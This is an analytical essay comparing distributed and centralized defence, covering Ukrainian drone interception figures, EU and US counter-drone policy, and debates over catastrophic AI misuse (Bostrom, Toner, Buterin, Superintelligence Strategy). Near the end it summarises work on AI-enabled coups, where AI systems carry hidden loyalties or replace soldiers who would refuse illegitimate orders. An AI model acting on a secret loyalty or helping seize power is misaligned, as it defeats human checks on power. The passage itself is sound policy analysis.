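Ukraine's reported interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, 2026). This roughly halved the share of drones that got through, and so doubled Russia's cost for each one that did. Jet-powered Shaheds then undid part of the gain. The table gives the General Staff's figures for 22 to 28 November, as reported in *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026) and *Ukraine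 shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

| Type of drone | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered Shaheds | 1,126 | 871 | 77% | 255 |
| All other long-range drones, including decoys | about 785 | about 715 | 91% | about 70 |

Jet-powered drones made up under 60% of the launches but nearly 80% of the drones that got through. A week later the commander-in-chief put the interception rate for jets at "at least 80%", so even Ukrainian officials don't quite agree. All these figures come from one side in the war, which has reasons to report success. The 91% figure also somewhat overstates the defence's success, because it includes decoys, and stopping a decoy prevents little damage.

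Companies account for a tiny share of Ukraine's interceptions. Ukrinform's *Приватна ППО знищила вже майже 90 повітряних цілей* (2026) gives the ministry's count of almost 90 targets destroyed between spring and mid-November. In October alone, Ukraine's forces intercepted more than 7,100 long-range attack drones and decoys, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The company totals are also uncertain. Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, noticed that the ministry credited "60+" targets to all private teams in mid-October and the same number to gun turrets alone two weeks later. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that a country can divide the work of shooting down drones among many military and volunteer crews, but not yet that companies can defend themselves.

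AI may make it more important to shoot drones down, because jamming does little against a drone that navigates by itself. Ukrainian forces first shot down AI-equipped versions of the Molniya, a small Russian strike drone, in late June.

### Brussels, the capitals and NATO

In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland, and NATO fighters shot some of them down with missiles that cost far more than the drones. The European Commission then proposed a "drone wall" along the eastern border. Governments further south and west asked why they should pay for a wall in another country, and by October the proposal had become the European Drone Defence Initiative, which is meant to cover the whole Union. Under the plan, the first parts were to be working by the end of 2026 and the whole system by the end of 2027.

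Since then, the argument has largely been about who is in charge. Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia or its ally Belarus, wanted European money quickly. France and Germany were wary of letting the Commission run defence projects, and Germany's defence minister doubted that a drone wall could be in place within three or four years. The Union's treaties favour the national governments because they leave national security to each member state and bar spending from the common budget on military operations.

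The EU has no authority to order anyone to fire. For most members, NATO runs the joint command of air defence, and each government keeps control of its own forces. The Commission influences defence through money and standards. It can lend governments up to €150 billion for arms, mostly for joint purchases, provided no more than 35% of the cost of the components comes from outside Europe. This arrangement is much closer to Spolaore's military alliance than to his political union, and it has the weakness he predicted, because a country far from Russia benefits from Polish radars whether or not it helps pay for them.

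### Counter-drone powers for American police

Until recently, only four federal departments in the United States could lawfully disable a drone. A sheriff who jammed one over a stadium risked breaking federal laws on aircraft sabotage, radio interference and wiretapping. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, extended this power to state and local police and prison authorities. Officers must have federal training and certification, use equipment from a federal list, and act only against a credible threat to places or events the law covers. The power expires in 2031 unless Congress renews it.

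The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so letting them counter drones could distribute air defence powers more widely than in almost any other country. The federal government still decides which agencies qualify, and it pays for much of the equipment through a $500 million grant programme. The first half of that money went mainly to states hosting matches in the 2026 football World Cup.

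It is also harder for American police than for Ukrainian gunners to decide what to shoot at. An unknown drone heading for a Ukrainian power station at night is probably Russian, while one over an American city probably belongs to a hobbyist or a roofer. If one flight in 100,000 is hostile and a detection system wrongly flags 1% of harmless flights, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real attacker. Federal agencies have had trouble with this too. In February 2026 the aviation regulator closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for several hours. According to press reports, border officers had used a military anti-drone laser on targets that included a party balloon, without first settling safety questions with the regulator.

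### Sensors that also watch people

Police often detect a drone by picking up the radio signals between it and its operator, which can also reveal the operator's location. This helps police find an attacker, but it can also expose a journalist filming a protest. American law lets trained officers intercept these signals without a warrant, but they generally can't keep the records for more than 180 days. Authorities have misused airspace rules before. During the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, they restricted flights over the town, citing safety, but in recordings obtained by the Associated Press, officials said the real purpose was to keep news helicopters away.

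The microphones Ukraine uses to detect drone engines can also pick up conversations. Designers can limit this by having each sensor process sound on the device and send out only an alert, much as SecureDNA checks a DNA order without reading it. Nearby residents can't easily verify that the sensors work this way, so an outside inspector would have to. Spreading detection across thousands of sensors with many owners also means there is more to inspect, and it could leave people with less privacy than a few military radars, which can't hear conversations.

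### Defenders with their own weapons

An interceptor drone with an explosive charge can hit a Shahed drone, but it can also hit a car. *Літаки, бойові дрони та захист чужих об'єктів* (2026) describes how the Ukrainian government loosened the rules for companies' air-defence units in November 2026. The units may now guard other firms under contract, use crewed aircraft and recruit at 18 instead of 21, and the government set rules for arming their interceptors with warheads. Allowing them to guard other firms creates a market for armed protection, in which the sellers have some interest in their customers staying afraid. The units remain under military command, and the air force must approve any transfer of weapons between companies.

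Ukraine has already had trouble with a rich man who paid for soldiers. In 2014, when the army was close to collapse, the billionaire Ihor Kolomoisky became governor of the Dnipropetrovsk region and helped to fund volunteer battalions that fought in the east. In March 2015 parliament changed a law, threatening his hold over a state-controlled oil company, and armed men occupied the company's headquarters. The president removed him as governor within days, and the battalions came under the army, the police and the National Guard. The government could do this because it had a stronger force to call on than he did.

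The air force could now cut a disobedient company off from the radar picture. Its crews would then struggle to find a Shahed 35 km away, but they could still see nearby targets, such as buildings. A stronger safeguard is that the company units are few and the army is large. This protects Ukrainians from the companies but doesn't restrain whoever commands the army. Political power has also moved to the centre even though the shooting is spread among many crews. Under martial law, Ukraine did not hold the presidential election due in 2024.

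## Arguments about more capable AI

Drone crews, health departments and software maintainers can share the work of defence because each has some affordable way to stop or limit an attack. Several writers expect more capable AI to produce weapons against which nobody has an affordable defence. These weapons don't yet exist, so the dispute rests on arguments and forecasts, and on how plausible their premises are.

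### A bomb made from a battery

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Keeping the method secret would have failed, because other physicists would have worked it out. Governments could have confiscated batteries and glass, but some people would have hidden theirs. Among the millions of people able to destroy a city, a few would have done it out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual".

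Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. States today can't reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, and no institution can reliably settle the gravest conflicts between states. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

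How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might well survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Bostrom's general remedy has two parts. First, police would need the ability to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI software would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers would be ready to step in. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Second, some global authority would have to compel reluctant states to adopt such policing,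 because a single state without it could be the source of a worldwide pandemic. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose. He warns that if a world government fell to a pernicious ideology, it might never let anyone try an alternative, and he doesn't claim that the benefits of such a system outweigh its dangers.

### Two governments, or several

The 2025 post on LessWrong applies similar reasoning to AI. Its author expects the American and Chinese governments to nationalise the first laboratories to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The two governments would then keep offensive capabilities from everyone else, perhaps by taking over the whole AI supply chain. The post is presented as a question, but its author thinks this would probably be tolerable, because people could live very well if even some of those in charge slightly preferred that they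 did. But that preference would have to survive every change of leadership, and it might have little effect on a ruler who came to see the public as a threat.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a less unified arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). To stop terrorists from getting dangerous AI, governments would track advanced chips, guard the files that make up the strongest models, and require safeguards on how people use those models. Between great powers, the proposal relies on deterrence. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The arrangement would centralize control over AI within states while leaving several states able to check one another.

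Those two aims conflict. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that a laboratory's security would have to keep terrorists out but still let rival governments see its progress and sabotage it. They also expect the balance to become less predictable if frontier AI stops depending on huge, conspicuous clusters of chips.

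### The premise that carries the argument

The case for a central power needs each of these claims to be true:

1. AI will make some weapon of mass destruction cheap enough for many people to obtain.
2. Some of those people will use it.
3. No defence that many separate bodies could afford would keep the damage tolerable.
4. A central authority could stop people from obtaining or using the weapon.
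5. That authority would be less dangerous than the weapon.

Opponents of central control often accept that weapons could be cheap and that some people would use them. The case for central control also depends on the claim that no affordable distributed defence exists. Bostrom himself says that a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford to stop the weapon from doing unacceptable damage. If such a defence arrived before the weapon spread, nobody would need to wear the surveillance device he calls a freedom tag.

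The claim is most plausible for biology. Barnett and Scher doubt that investing in defence can solve the problem, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) say they have found no satisfactory answer to AI that puts such threats within almost anyone's reach. Today's balance between attack and defence may not be permanent, since cheap interceptors reversed it for drones, but no comparable reversal has yet happened for engineered pathogens.

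The LessWrong post adds that defending against one threat isn't enough. A society that could contain an ordinary engineered virus might still be unable to stop mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or swarms of insect-sized weapons. If ten such weapons appeared and there was a 90% chance of finding an affordable defence against each, the chance of finding defences against all ten would be only 35%. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on defence alone, but it is equally serious for a central authority, which would also have to suppress all ten. The 35% figure also assumes that the ten chances are independent, and they aren't, because some defences work against many weapons at once, as when an air filter catches a virus that nobody has identified.

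### Keeping a cheap weapon scarce

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues against the claim that an authority could keep dangerous AI from spreading. She notes that the most advanced AI costs more to train each year, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government worried about novices engineering smallpox has to restrict a fixed level of ability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, the cost would be $46,000 after four years and $4,600 after six.

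The history of controlling nuclear weapons is therefore less encouraging than it looks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that control took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking each year, so that inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

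The LessWrong post accepts that enforcement becomes more invasive and less effective as AI spreads, and concludes that the leading powers should restrict access to dangerous capabilities early. They would have to act quickly, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

Toner would use that gap differently. She calls it an *adaptation buffer*, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could train power grid operators, stockpile masks, expand disease monitoring and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. She supports modest delays in releasing models because they lengthen the buffer, but she does not support trying to stop the spread indefinitely.

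Bernardi and colleagues sort such preparations by whether they make an attack harder to attempt, make an attempt less likely to succeed, or limit the damage after it succeeds. For attacks on a power grid, the three might be international agreements to prosecute hackers, better detection of break-ins, and spare equipment with plans for rapid repair. Because their effects multiply, three measures that each only halve what they act on would cut expected damage to an eighth. Bernardi and colleagues recommend using these measures to complement controls on AI models, not replace them.

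A buffer helps only if people use it. Generous and colleagues observe that governments have long been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never appear. Most of the flaws reported through Anthropic's programme were still unfixed months later, although everyone involved knew that attackers would soon have similar tools. Toner herself doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived at once.

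Bostrom raises a harder case, in which someone publishes a simple method of mass killing and society has hours or days to respond. He concludes that a surveillance system would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. Filters and stockpiles would also have to exist beforehand, and would cost some money even if the weapon never appeared. But an unused surveillance system would remain available to the next government, a risk Bostrom acknowledges and calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

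### Easy defence and free politics

Vitalik Buterin's case for d/acc is about politics as well as safety. He argues that decentralized and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He also expects somebody to offer protection and then stay in charge permanently, much as Carneiro's war leader did. He names Switzerland and the Southeast Asian highlands as models and contrasts them with the lords and castles of medieval Europe.

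That contrast weakens the simple version of his claim, because castles also made defence easy, but only for the lords. Easy defence protects whoever can build the defences, which may be free towns or small tyrannies. Buterin avoids this problem only because d/acc separately requires technology to spread control. Even with that requirement, the Swiss cantons and highland villages are imperfect models, since several cantons ruled subjects who had no vote and the highlanders relied largely on distance for protection.

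Buterin takes most seriously the objection that superintelligence may be only a few years away. If it is, society can't just wait for better vaccines and safer software, and must also slow the dangerous work. His preferred answer is legal liability. He would first hold users liable, because they decide what an AI does, and then the companies that build or supply it, because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making owners liable when an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to do harm, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

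A firm can't lose more than its assets in a lawsuit, so liability gives a firm with $1 billion no more reason to prevent $200 billion of harm than to prevent $2 billion. Buterin also concedes that lawsuits don't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

If he became convinced that the world needed stronger measures, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies couldn't exempt a favoured army. This is a large concession from someone so wary of central authority. A general shutdown would also stop the AI that defenders run in data centres to find and repair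 flaws, a drawback he doesn't discuss.

He calls both measures stopgaps, since he expects a laptop to do within about five years what takes a supercomputer today.

### Fewer actors or safer targets

Suppose that N separate people or groups could each carry out a catastrophic attack, and that each has a chance p of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody attacks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one attack is

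1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom also argues that as the number of independent actors grows, the chance that somebody acts approaches certainty. The figures in the table are invented.

| Actors able to attack (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
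| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% |

Cutting the number of actors (N) tenfold has almost exactly the same effect as cutting each actor's chance of carrying out a successful attack (p) tenfold, so the formula gives no reason to prefer restricting access over making attacks fail. A government could reduce N by controlling chips or models. Hospitals, software firms and cities could reduce p without controlling anyone, because p depends on how often attempts succeed as well as how often people try.

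The danger comes from growth in N, the number of capable actors. If N doubled every year from 1,000, it would reach 32,000 after five years, and with the success rate p unchanged, the yearly risk would be 96%. Defenders could hold the risk steady only by halving p every year, and the disputed premise is about whether they can keep doing so.

Limiting damage doesn't appear in the formula, but it can matter just as much. Suppose the first row describes attacks that would each kill 10 million people, for an expected toll of a million deaths a year. If vaccines and masks cut the toll of each attack to a million, the expected toll falls to 100,000 a year, even though attacks are just as frequent. Limiting damage is no longer an option if a single attack could kill nearly everyone.

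Bostrom argues that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows to within several powers of ten how many it would take to devastate civilization. Halving the number lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten. That changes the outcome in a tenth of cases if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and in a twentieth if it spans six.

The same reasoning applies to his own remedy. Surveillance that caught 90% of attackers would reduce their number by a factor of ten, which would avert disaster in only a sixth to a third of cases. This is why he asks for almost perfectly reliable policing. A central authority that caught most attackers, but not nearly all, might take away a great deal of freedom and still leave most of the danger.

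### When the centre is the danger

A central authority also adds a risk of its own. If c is the yearly chance that it abuses its power catastrophically, the total risk becomes

1 − (1 − p)^N × (1 − c).

Starting from the table's first row, suppose an authority cuts the number of capable actors from 1,000 to 10. The risk of an attack falls from 9.5% to 0.1%. With c at 2%, the total risk is 2.1%, so the authority is well worth having. With c at 10%, the total is slightly higher than it would be without the authority. But if distributed defences had already cut p tenfold, the risk without an authority would be only 1.0%, and adding the authority with c at 2% would double it.

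The formula treats an attack and a seizure of power as equally bad, which may make the authority look better than it should. Many attacks leave survivors who can rebuild, whereas an AI-backed dictatorship might last indefinitely. If the chance of falling into one is 2% a year, the chance over 50 years is 64%.

Nobody knows the value of c, but there are reasons to think AI would raise it. Bostrom notes that the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still failed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse such orders, removing a long-standing safeguard against coups.

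One argument is that more capable AI could concentrate political power in three ways. A head of state might staff the army and ministries with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then rely on. Or a small group might have sole use of AI that outperforms everyone else at strategy, weapons design or cyberattack. Restricting the strongest AI to one or two governments would deliberately create the third situation. Such a policy could therefore reduce the danger from terrorists while increasing the danger from the people enforcing it.

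Davidson also discussed these scenarios on the Future of Life Institute's podcast and estimated the risk over the next five and thirty years. Any such estimate is a judgement, since no AI-enabled coup has happened. The proposed safeguards include AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, outside audits to check those systems for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single supplier controls all of it.

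Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures on their risk of misuse, war and "lock-in", by which they mean a world stuck with harmful values or a stable authoritarian regime.

| Future | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little regulation, much as today | High | Mid | Mid |
| The United States races to control AI worldwide | Low | High | High |
| States deter one another by threatening sabotage | Low | High | Mid |
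| States build a shared off switch, then halt frontier AI | Low | Low | Mid |

The first two rows show the dilemma, with an American monopoly lowering the risk of misuse but raising the risk of lock-in. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour the off switch, so they are weak evidence that it would work best. But even these researchers don't rate its risk of lock-in as low.

### A few inputs, several keys

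Writers who disagree about central power in general agree on some narrow uses of it. Bostrom suggests letting a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to stop frontier AI together, even if they never use it. Buterin would accept something close to this in an emergency.

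These proposals have the practical advantage of controlling things rather than people. Inspectors can watch a few chip factories or several hundred DNA suppliers without making anyone wear a camera. The rest of the defence can stay with those who already provide it. Generous and colleagues mention that a government could pay for rapid countermeasures spread around the country, which would centralize the funding but leave control of the equipment dispersed.

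Requiring several bodies to approve access can then limit the danger from whoever controls these inputs. Suppose that three bodies must all agree before anyone can search a set of private records, and that each has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are corrupt is 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single body. If one president appoints all three, the chance could be close to 1 in 20 again.

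The same rule works differently when the machinery stops unless everyone agrees. Under Buterin's plan, any one of the three bodies could halt the world's industrial AI by withholding its signature. If each had a 5% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, there would be a 14% chance that at least one did. Requiring two bodies to refuse would cut this to 0.7%, but then a single body that correctly saw a disaster coming could not stop it. The number of bodies that must refuse should therefore depend on whether a wrongful shutdown or a failure to shut down would do more harm.

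Controlling inputs would not help against Bostrom's imaginary bomb, whose ingredients are in every house. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that AI did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, but that this might be true only of the technology of the time. If such a weapon did appear, governments might turn to mass surveillance despite its dangers. Bostrom proposes a version of such surveillance in which several independent parties must approve any use, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to building it, but leaves open how likely this is to succeed in practice.
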